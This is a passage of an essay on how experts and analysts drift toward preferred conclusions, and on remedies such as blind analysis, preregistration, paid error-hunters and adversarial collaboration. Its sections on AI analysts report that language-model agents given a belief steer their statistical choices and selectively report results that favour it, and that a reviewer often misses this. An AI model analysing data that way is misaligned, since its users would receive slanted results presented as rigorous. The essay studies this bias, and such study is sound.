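3. The examiner may revise the first notes only within set limits, and must record every change.
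4. Information that the comparison does not require, such as a confession, comes last or not at all.

The first step matters because a smudged mark can be read in several ways, and an examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may, in good faith, find its features in the smudge. Writing the features down first is a form of blind analysis, since the examiner records the evidence before knowing which reading would produce a match. It only requires withholding some of the data, not disguising it with a secret offset. But the laboratory needs someone else to read the whole case file and decide what to pass on to the examiner.

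### Experts who believed that one side had hired them

None of the examiners stood to gain from a particular answer. An expert witness may, because a lawyer who likes the opinion may hire the witness again. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and colleagues had already found that in 23 Texas trials about whether sex offenders were too dangerous to release, experts hired by the prosecution gave higher psychopathy scores than experts hired by the defence. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the difference as 1.03 standard deviations. But lawyers choose their experts, so the prosecution may simply have chosen people who give high scores whoever hires them.

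Experts choose their clients as well. Short describes a survey of 206 American forensic psychologists in which 9% would take death penalty cases only from the defence. Those less supportive of the death penalty were more likely to set this limit. Only random assignment can separate the effect of being hired by one side from the effect of lawyers and experts choosing each other.

#### The experiment

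For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two tests in return for a day of paid work. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 returned about three weeks later to score case files for $400.

First they met for 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. As a prosecutor, he said his office tried to help the court see that the offenders it brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. Nobody's pay depended on the scores, but *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog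 account of the experiment, reports that he hinted at future work in both roles.

Everyone then scored the same offenders from identical files. Four participants guessed that the case was a sham, and the researchers discarded their scores. Short gives the final number as 99, so a few more must have dropped out of the analysis for other reasons.

The experts used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) runs from 0 to 40 and requires judgments of character, such as whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of another sexual offence, is more structured and leaves less to judgment. The table gives the gap between the two sides in standard deviations of the experts' scores. The last column converts this gap into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert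 does, assuming normally distributed scores. Without bias, this chance would be 50%.

| Instrument | Gap between the sides | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

The PCL-R range covers the three main cases. The researchers had added a fourth offender with very few psychopathic traits to see whether the gap would shrink when there was little room to score lower, and it shrank somewhat. On the Static-99R, Short says none of the differences was statistically significant, but according to the blog account, one of the four was. The differences were in the same direction as on the PCL-R, so a small bias is more likely than none.

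#### How large the gap was

On the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than defense experts did. People often treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy, so this difference can matter a good deal to an offender who scores near 30.

The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court might. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairings. Marcus Boccaccini, who designed the experiment with Murrie, told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairings.

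That comparison probably overstates the effect of allegiance. The 3% figure assumes that experts score as consistently as they do in research settings, but these experts also disagreed widely with colleagues on their own side. For one offender, prosecution scores ran from about 12 to 35 and defence scores from about 17 to 34. An average gap of three points and the effect sizes in the table imply a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 points among experts on the same side. With that much scatter, one expert would exceed another by more than six points in about 12% to 22% of pairings even without allegiance, so allegiance raised the share of large gaps from somewhere in that range rather than from 3%.

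The bias is hard to explain away because the experts were randomly assigned to the side they worked for. It did not come from a few extreme experts, and the researchers found nothing about an individual that predicted it, including experience and attitudes to sex offenders. Murrie summed up the experts' own explanations as "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them." Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and experienced experts suspected beginners.

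The experiment had no neutral group, so it shows how far apart the two sides were but not how far each had moved. If both moved equally, each moved about 1.5 points. Real cases suggest that the shifts are not equal. When two neutral raters rescored the files of 44 offenders whom opposing experts had already scored, their scores agreed almost perfectly with each other and poorly with those of either side. They also gave higher scores than the hired experts, so if the neutral raters were right, averaging the two sides' scores would have given too low a score. However, the neutral raters worked only from files, while experts in real cases may also interview the offender.

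#### Less subjective instruments and reminders of duty

The smaller gap on the Static-99R suggests that strict scoring rules help, but they restrain only the scoring. Once the score is fixed, an expert still has freedom in explaining what it means, which usually involves quoting how many people with that score reoffended in some comparison group. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* reports a survey of 109 evaluators about this step by Caroline Chevalier and colleagues. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting practices that convey the lowest possible risk. The survey did not assign anyone to a side, so this difference may partly reflect which evaluators choose defence work.

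Experts may also be less biased when the evidence is clear. In an experiment by McAuliff and Arter, which Short describes, 25 expert witnesses read a police interview with an allegedly abused child. They were randomly assigned to work for the prosecution or the defence, and to read an interview with or without suggestive questions. The proportion of statements favouring the prosecution was 0.84 standard deviations higher among the prosecution's experts than among the defence's. The effect was stronger when the interview was not blatantly flawed. With only 25 people in four groups, the details are uncertain, but the pattern resembles the students' fingerprint judgments, which emotional stories affected only when the prints were unclear.

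Short tested a simpler remedy, reminding people of an expert's duty to the court. Thirty-eight participants read a police interrogation and material from the defence, and some also read about this duty. The reminder did not reduce the bias, but an experiment of that size would probably have detected only a very large improvement, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. Murrie's experts, however, showed bias even though their professional codes already required objectivity.

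### Hiding the client from the expert

If the bias comes from knowing the client, one remedy is to hide the client's identity, as law professor Christopher Robertson proposed in his 2010 article *Blind Expertise*. A party to a lawsuit goes to an intermediary, which chooses a qualified expert, pays the fee and sends the case materials without revealing who asked. The expert writes an opinion, and the party decides whether to use it. Only an expert who will testify needs to learn which side is paying. Expert Institute's *“Blinding” Expert Witnesses* describes a stricter version in which the people who choose the expert don't know which side is paying either.

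Robertson argued that parties would use blinded experts voluntarily. A jury should find a blinded expert more convincing, and a party risks little more than the fee because existing rules let it withhold an unfavourable opinion.

The right to discard opinions is also the main weakness. A party that dislikes the first blind opinion can pay for a second and present only that one, much as the employer in the earlier example redid unwelcome readings. Each expert may be completely blind, but the party sees every opinion and can pick the one it wants. The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach calls this expert mining. Robertson, replying to him in 2014, proposed what he called a conditional-disclosure rule as the solution. Any such rule would work only if jurors who hear that an expert was blind also hear how many other blind experts the party consulted.

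The materials might also reveal who the client is. A party chooses which documents to send and how to word the question, and an experienced expert may recognise one side's approach. An intermediary can screen the file, but may need help from the opposing side to know what is missing.

In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial to test whether a blinded expert was more persuasive than an ordinary one. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which promotes the procedure, claims that new evidence shows a "tremendous advantage" for parties who use it. An advantage with jurors would give litigants a reason to hire blinded experts, but it would not show that those experts are more accurate.

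Murrie's experiment supports the proposal indirectly. The two groups had identical files and differed only in what the lawyer had told them. An expert who had never met the lawyer would have had no side to favour. A direct test would add a third group that works through an intermediary, and would compare all three with a neutral score or, better, with what the offenders later did. Blinding would not address the wide disagreement among experts on the same side.

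### Longer careers and larger stakes

The experts in Murrie's study had a 15-minute talk, a day's pay and a hint of more work, and their scores moved far enough apart to matter in court. Real experts may spend months with the lawyers and gather their own evidence, and the researchers expected them to be more strongly influenced. The larger gap in the Texas trials is consistent with that, but part of that gap comes from lawyers choosing their experts, and nobody knows how much.

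Stronger pressure may also come with stronger restraints. An expert in a real trial expects hostile questions and has a reputation to protect, whereas Murrie's participants scored files that no opponent was going to examine. We therefore can't assume that a stake a hundred times as large would produce a proportionally larger bias, or even that it would always increase the bias. Researchers who re-measured the work of paid auditors have studied something closer to a real commercial relationship.

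None of these experiments involved an employee with shares whose value depends on the answer, or a scientist who has spent ten years on the project under review. Unlike Murrie's experts, such people often decide which tests to run, so a preference can influence the evidence before anyone scores it. They also make many judgments in a row, and a small bias in each could add up, as it can in a series of slightly favourable cuts. They usually reach conclusions in groups whose members share an interest, while every judge in these experiments worked alone.

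## Studies of fixing the method before the result is seen

A researcher often decides whom to exclude, what to measure and which statistics to use, and so has more freedom than a forensic expert who scores a file with an instrument somebody else designed. Preregistration and blind analysis both fix those choices before the researcher knows the result, but only blind analysis lets the researcher see the data, in scrambled form, while making them.

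Data often have unexpected features that call for a change in the planned analysis. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by three researchers who favour blinding, criticises preregistration for treating such a change the same as one made to hunt for a significant result. Under preregistration, either change makes the analysis exploratory, so it can suggest a hypothesis but no longer counts as a test of one. A blind analyst can adapt the analysis and still test the hypothesis, because the scrambled data show the unexpected feature without showing how it affects the answer. The procedure needs at least two people, a data manager who scrambles the data and an analyst who works on them.

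### Shuffling the labels

Suppose eight people take part in a 14-night trial of a sleeping pill, four on the drug and four on a placebo. The data manager shuffles the labels before giving the analyst the file, so the analyst sees everything in this invented table except the fourth column.

| Person | Pills taken (of 14) | Extra sleep (minutes a night) | Real label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
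| A | 14 | 40 | drug | placebo |
| B | 13 | 30 | drug | drug |
| C | 5 | −20 | drug | placebo |
| D | 14 | 50 | drug | placebo |
| E | 14 | 20 | placebo | drug |
| F | 12 | 10 | placebo | placebo |
| G | 14 | 90 | placebo | drug |
| H | 6 | 0 | placebo | drug |

Without the labels, an analyst can still see that C and H took fewer than half their pills and that G's 90 minutes is far above anyone else's figure, perhaps because the sleep tracker counted lying still as sleep. The analyst could reasonably drop any of these people, or keep everyone and compare medians, which a single extreme value hardly affects.

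| Rule | Benefit of the drug, real labels (minutes) | Benefit of the drug, shuffled labels (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | −5 | +15 |
| Drop C and H | 0 | +13 |
| Drop G | +15 | −3 |
| Drop C, G and H | +25 | −8 |
| Keep everyone, compare medians | +20 | 0 |

An analyst who works for the manufacturer and can see the real labels has a decent reason to drop all three people and report a benefit of 25 minutes. With the shuffled labels, the same analyst gets the best-looking result by keeping everyone, and then learns at unblinding that the drug reduces sleep by five minutes. A different shuffle would have favoured a different rule. The analyst can still ask whether five pills are a fair test of the drug and whether the tracker is accurate, but cannot tell which answer would help the manufacturer.

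A preregistered plan might have excluded people who skipped their pills, but would probably not have mentioned faulty trackers. The researchers would then have to either keep a reading they distrust and report no benefit, or drop it after seeing that doing so raises the benefit to 25 minutes.

Shuffling the labels also hides things the analyst ought to know, such as whether people on the drug stopped taking their pills more often than people on the placebo. In *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) show how to blind three replication studies. They prefer to shuffle the outcome and leave everything else in place. They keep each participant's questionnaire answers together so the analyst can check them for consistency. The analyst can also see how many people in each group failed the questions testing whether they understood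 the task, and can decide what to do about it before knowing whether the replication succeeded.

Analysts can unblind themselves by accident. If the sleeping pill causes a dry mouth and the file lists side effects, the analyst can guess who took it. General knowledge can have the same effect. An analyst measuring how fast trading in a fund has grown can count shares or dollars. Anyone who knows that the price rose can work out, even from shuffled data, that dollars will show faster growth.

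### Heart trials before and after registration

MacCoun and Perlmutter cited an early study of the effects of preregistration, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It covered 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where investigators declare their primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered before publication, while all 25 later ones had. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) and 2 of the later ones (8%).

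The best reason to credit registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to make that measure primary after seeing the data, they could have reported 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) as successes, almost the rate from before 2000. The earlier investigators had some of that freedom, since they never specified a primary outcome in seven of their 30 papers.

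But all of the later trials had registered and none of the earlier ones had, so any other change around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that later trials faced tougher comparisons, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

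In their list, 16 of the earlier trials but only 4 of the later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can usually change more easily than it can prevent deaths. This difference does not explain the drop in trials showing a benefit, because the number still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

The dates fit the case for registration less well. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, so their investigators had begun work before the law that created the registry. None of the twelve showed a benefit. Registration may have stopped those investigators from switching outcomes before they published, but it cannot have shaped the original designs. The later treatments may also have been less effective. Ten of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins, omega-3 fatty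 acids, magnesium or an antibiotic, and perhaps these don't prevent heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. It probably caused some of it, but we can't tell how much from their data.

Registration did not stop the investigators from reporting the twelve benefits on other measures, which bears on the common complaint that fixing the plan in advance loses discoveries. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* quotes the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who wrote in 1956 that researchers may run statistical tests on exploratory findings as long as they realise that the results are not evidence. That is the right rule when someone has tried many measures. But if one of the twelve benefits was real, confirming it would take another large trial, and patients would have to wait.

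### Psychology papers

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports, which journals promise to publish whatever the result, with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports have less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both. Selective publication would have to be extreme to explain the difference in success rates by itself. If researchers tested equally good hypotheses in both formats, 44 of every 100 ordinary studies would succeed and 56 would fail. For 96% of the published papers to report success, journals could publish only about two of the 56 failures. It seems more likely that some failures became successes during the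 analysis, or that the hypotheses were not equally good. Researchers may choose a registered report because they doubt a claim, for example when repeating a famous experiment they suspect is wrong.

Preregistration without the journal's promise looks much weaker. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, in *Preregistration in practice*. They expected fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors in the preregistered studies, but found none of these differences. The journal's promise may therefore matter more than the plan. Researchers who already worked carefully may also have seen little reason to change, or the plans may not have bound anyone.

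Some evidence supports the last explanation. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* compared plans with the published studies and found that they differed mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions, which are the choices that let an analyst steer the result. A plan may also be too vague to violate. If the plan said only "We will exclude outliers", the sleep researchers could keep or drop G, and a reader could not object to either choice.

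Some departures from a preregistered plan improve a study. Willroth and Atherton (2024) give mistakes in data collection, requests from journal reviewers and typing errors that change a plan's meaning as reasons for departing from it, and they want researchers to report every departure. An unreported departure is worse than having no plan, because the label "preregistered" makes readers trust the result more. Readers can discover the departure only by comparing the paper with the plan line by line.

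### 120 teams, half of them blind

All these comparisons are weakened because researchers chose whether to preregister or had to do so at a particular time. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, instead randomly assigned 120 teams to preregistration or analysis blinding and gave them all the same questions and data. The data came from a new survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries, and the main question was whether religious people report higher well-being. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis, and 59 developed theirs on a scrambled version of the data. Every team then received the real data and carried out its plan.

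The blind teams departed from their plans less often than the preregistering teams, and on fewer points when they did. The published Bayes factor is 71, meaning the results were 71 times as likely if blinding reduces departures as under the rival hypothesis. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, gives a Bayes factor of only 11. It puts the probability of a departure at 38% for preregistering teams and 20% for blind ones. That would mean about 23 preregistering teams departed from their plans, compared with 12 blind teams, a gap that chance would produce roughly 4% of the time. The evidence is good, but weaker than the published figure suggests.

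Of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding participants, 10 had preregistered, as had 8 of the 9 that changed how they measured religiosity. This fits the theory, because both choices are hard to make without seeing the data. The researchers had expected blinding to save time, but it took about as long as preregistration.

The experiment shows that blinding leaves researchers with fewer decisions to make after they have seen the result. It measured how well teams said they kept to their plans, not whether they reached the right answer, which nobody knew. A team that followed a bad plan could therefore still score well. The experiment cannot show how much either method reduces bias, because no group worked with the real data from the start. Most of the teams also probably had little to gain from a particular answer.

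### How far apart honest analysts end up

The religion project also shows how much results can vary among teams that all fixed their methods in advance. On the main question, 99 teams reported results in a comparable form, and all 99 found that religious people reported higher well-being, with zero outside the margin of error. The typical team's estimate differed from the median by about 30% of the median. On the second question, whether this link depends on how normal religion is in a country, the effect was about a third as large and teams disagreed more. About two-thirds found an effect clearly different from zero, and 54% concluded that the evidence for one was good. Blinding and preregistration don't remove this kind of disagreement, so a single team's result can mislead readers even when nobody has steered it toward a preferred conclusion.

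In the earlier study of red cards in football, Silberzahn and Uhlmann sent each of the 29 teams descriptions of the other teams' methods without the results, so that the teams could judge the methods alone. The teams considered some methods less defensible than others, but they did not agree on which was best.

Studies with human teams take a lot of work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, estimate that one finance project with 164 teams took about 27 person-years. They gave a similar task to 150 AI agents, language models that write and run their own code, for $1,558. The agents used ten years of trading records from a large American share fund to estimate, among other things, how fast trading volume had grown. The middle half of their growth estimates spanned almost 11 percentage points a year. Nearly all of the spread came from whether an agent counted shares or dollars,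 and among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a percentage point. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who saw only one report would not know how much the estimate depended on that choice.

### Watching a preference take effect

Researchers studying human analysts normally see only the final result. AI agents can log every analysis they try, so Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, could examine how a preference affected the analysis at each stage. They gave each agent a short paragraph expressing one of two opposing beliefs, for example that immigration weakens or strengthens public support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

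In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew with each round and widened again when they chose what to report. The logs contain an example of asymmetric scrutiny. Two agents ran almost the same simple model and found that support for welfare was slightly lower where there was more immigration. The agent with the anti-immigration belief accepted this as a consistent pattern and did not look for a correction. The agent with the opposite belief suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and decided to correct for them, which was sensible.

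On immigration, the final gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break the link between immigration and welfare attitudes, the agents still reported opposite results, each favouring its own side, with a gap about 40% as large as on the real data. Checking the finished work would not have helped much, because an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most human experts agreed in 31 of the 40 cases they examined.

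This is the most direct evidence so far for hiding the result, although it comes from machines. If opposing beliefs make almost no difference until the results come in, an analyst who can't see the results has little information with which to steer the analysis towards a preferred answer. The shuffled data also support hiding the result, because steering towards an answer in them does no harm if the analyst knows that the real data are still to come and must accept whatever they show. A direct test would give some agents scrambled outcomes and compare the final gap between them with the gap between agents that could see everything.

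The effect of belief alone may depend on the setting. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 AI analyses on three datasets and found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible. Telling agents to look for support produced larger shifts. Agents given the strongest instructions of this kind declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the sceptical agents did, depending on the dataset. Miao and colleagues may have found more bias because their agents had to pick one result out of 100, which gave them more opportunity to choose a result that fitted their preference. An agent told to hold a belief may also be playing a role, and may not behave as a scientist with a career at stake would.

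Miao and colleagues also used the agents' work to judge human research. They compared the human teams' results with 4,392 of the agents' analyses of the immigration data that had passed review. If the human results were typical, 5% of them would fall among the most extreme 5% of the agents' results. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. This suggests selective reporting, though significant results tend to be extreme anyway. Among the agents' own significant results, 17% were that extreme, so 17% is a fairer baseline for the 40% figure than 5%. About a fifth of the human analyses also used methods that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents' range was too narrow.

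Each run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, anyone with an existing dataset can try every plausible analysis, pick the best and then preregister it as if it were new. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a related problem in studies of language models. Preregistration protects a study because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a plan, but a researcher can question a released model repeatedly before writing the plan. The remedy in the title is to commit to an analysis of a model that is not out yet. Blinding can still work for data that already exist, but only if someone else holds the real outcomes and the analyst has no other copy.

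## Red teams, adversarial collaboration and independent replication

Blinding and preregistration restrain the analyst. Another safeguard is to have the conclusion tested by people who do not share the analyst's preference. Their findings depend on what they are free to do. A critic can attack only an argument that somebody has already made, while an opponent in an adversarial collaboration can help design the test. An outsider who replicates a study may never engage with the original argument.

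### Assigned and sincere critics

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people who received an expert's recommendation along with a devil's advocate's critique of it made better decisions, on average, than people who received the recommendation alone. He found no such clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, a method in which the critic also develops a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

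Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other participants. Two of these others agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some versions a third, person B, argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments, and B's were the same in either case.

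*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, in which people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for their own first opinion. Those participants did not know what the advocate really believed, so the 2001 study varied this. One advocate's real opinion was unknown, another's matched the assigned position, and a third's contradicted it. The study also measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants produced. Sincere, unprompted dissent was more effective than all three kinds of advocate, including the one who believed the assigned position.

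An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, and a sincere critic better still. But Nemeth and colleagues measured how people thought, not whether they reached a true conclusion. Sincerity probably matters more when a critic has to persuade a group than when the critic can show the mistake, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. The scripts also kept effort equal, whereas in a real meeting a sincere dissenter would probably prepare better and persist longer than someone playing a part.

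### Paying people to find errors

Referees review most scientific papers before publication, but they seldom check the data or the code. Nuzzo cites a 2011 analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, which found that over a tenth of the p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, were wrong. Among the errors big enough to change whether a result counted as significant, more than 90% favoured the researchers' expectations, a greater imbalance than random mistakes alone would produce. Selective publication may explain part of this imbalance, since a paper whose error hid a significant result was less likely to be published.

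In 2020 a group of psychologists paid critics to look for problems in a manuscript that Nicholas Coles and three co-authors had volunteered and were ready to submit (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020, *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*). The organisers chose five critics from 22 volunteers, covering statistics, study design, the subject matter, the code and one open category. Each critic received $200 and had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for each critical problem, and Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who acted as neutral arbiter, decided which problems qualified.

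The critics filed 107 reports. Arslan counted 18 separate critical issues (Lakens and Tiokhin give 19 further down the same post). Five were major. Two of these were unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation, and the other three were a poor calculation of how many participants the study needed, a wrongly reported statistical test, and missing information about the sample. Coles and his co-authors held the manuscript back and began a new study to address some of the problems.

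The announcement, reproduced in *Get your research project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020), had offered $100 for every critical problem, up to $2,000. Arslan ended up awarding $100 for problems that might invalidate a conclusion and $10 or $20 for minor ones, so the donation came to $660. Including the critics' stipends, the review cost $332 for each of the five major errors. That is little compared with the cost of running a study on a faulty design, but the critics started after the data had been collected, when design faults were no longer cheap to fix.

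The organisers decided against rewarding critics with co-authorship, because a co-author whose criticism was too severe could prevent their own paper from being published. The critics said in interviews that the donations had hardly motivated them and that they enjoyed finding errors for decent pay. The trial covered one manuscript with willing authors and had no comparison group of ordinary referees, so it could not show how much paid critics add, and Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that "it can be done."

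Arslan then helped to start a larger programme, ERROR, with Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern. It pays reviewers to check influential published psychology papers. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reported in August 2024 that the university had provided 250,000 Swiss francs over four years for about 100 reviews. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 that grows with the seriousness of the errors. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Reviewers and authors therefore have opposite stakes in the verdict. The reviewer's stake is deliberate and modelled on the bounties that software companies pay hackers.

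ERROR's main difficulty has been getting access to authors' data and code, for which it asks their consent. For the first 134 papers it selected, 17 authors agreed. Reviewers were also hard to find, because many people with the right skills are doctoral students or postdocs, who may depend on the good opinion of the scientists they would be correcting.

Elson wrote in *The ERROR project* that ERROR had published four reviews by July 2025, and that one paper had a major error that affected a core conclusion. Four reviews are too few to estimate the rate of such errors in the literature as a whole, which could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Authors who agree to a review are also probably more careful than those who ignore the invitation. Even a review that finds no major errors can miss some. In the first review, Russell Poldrack of Stanford found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by Jan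 Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa. Wessel then used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that his dataset contained at least one more undetected error.

### Team B

These critics had no particular wish to see the paper fail, but the critics in a famous 1976 CIA exercise did have a view. An advisory board to the US president thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. It had some grounds, because analysts in the 1960s had predicted fewer Soviet missiles than later appeared. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let panels of outsiders study the same secret evidence as the CIA's own analysts and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet strategic aims and is usually what people mean by Team B.

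The panel's report stated that the organisers had chosen members known to be more pessimistic about the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies were. The panel made some reasonable criticisms, for example that the CIA's analysts counted weapons carefully but tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. But its own forecasts were strongly biased toward a greater threat. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. It found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one undetected.

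An analyst who treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment can keep a preferred conclusion whatever the evidence is. Team B scrutinised reassuring findings in the way it accused the CIA of scrutinising alarming ones. Like the opponent in the earlier worked example, it reduced the risk of missing a danger but raised the risk of a false alarm, which helps when the first team leans towards "safe". But the CIA later concluded that its own estimates from the period had also exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise, so Team B's push for higher estimates took readers further from the truth.

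Team B did not have to state, before it saw the evidence, which findings would count against its view, and no neutral party judged between the two estimates. Its members could also speak to the press, and newspapers had reported their conclusions by the end of the year. An organisation that picks critics for their opinions gets sincere dissenters, as Nemeth would recommend, but it also needs rules that bind both sides.

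### Designing the test with an opponent

An adversarial collaboration provides such rules. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an early protocol in 2001, after Kahneman grew tired of exchanges in which rivals criticised each other's papers and conceded nothing. Versions differ, but a full one runs roughly as follows.

1. The rivals restate their disagreement as a claim about something they can measure, in words that both accept.
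2. They choose a neutral arbiter, who settles disputes and keeps the data.
3. They design the study together. Either side can object that a design is unfair, but only before the data exist.
4. Each side writes down what it expects to happen and which results would count against its own view, and the arbiter files these predictions.
5. Neutral researchers collect and analyse the data, preferably in more than one laboratory.
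6. The rivals publish together whatever the result is. If they read it differently, each adds its own comment.

The third and fourth steps are the main guard against motivated conclusions. A scientist who dislikes a result can nearly always find a fault in the method afterwards, but here the scientist has already approved it. They also limit the sceptic, who might otherwise run a careless experiment, find nothing and call it a refutation.

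Few researchers volunteer for adversarial collaboration. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a Dutch psychologist, told Nuzzo that for those whose work is in question the invitation is "about as attractive as putting one's head on a guillotine". He found one willing group, which had reported that moving the eyes from side to side helps people remember events. The joint experiment did not reproduce the effect. The sceptics remained sceptical and the proponents did not think one failure settled the matter, but the two sides wrote that they had come slightly closer.

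#### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration, whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2025, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to densely connected networks, mainly at the back of the brain. Leading advocates of each, among them Stanislas Dehaene for the first and Giulio Tononi for the second, agreed on predictions in advance. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, ran the experiments.

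The consortium showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay in synchrony for as long as a picture was visible, but the consortium did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the front of the brain also carried little information about some things that people could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. Each theory also made correct predictions.

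Neither theory's leading advocates abandoned it. A supporter of workspace theory can argue, for instance, that people may not have paid attention to the moment when a picture vanished. That could be true, but the theory's own advocates had accepted the prediction, so readers can see that the excuse came after the result and judge it accordingly. A harder problem is that both sides have a reason to offer only predictions whose failure would do their theory little damage. An adversarial collaboration can therefore leave the core of each theory untested, and readers have to ask how central the failed predictions were.

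#### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Some disagreements are about events that no experiment can produce. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which roughly means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven worried participants were all experts in the subject, and most of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They exchanged arguments during April and May 2023.

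The worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from about 0.10% to 0.12%. Ordinary evidence could not close this gap. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a consistent forecaster would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

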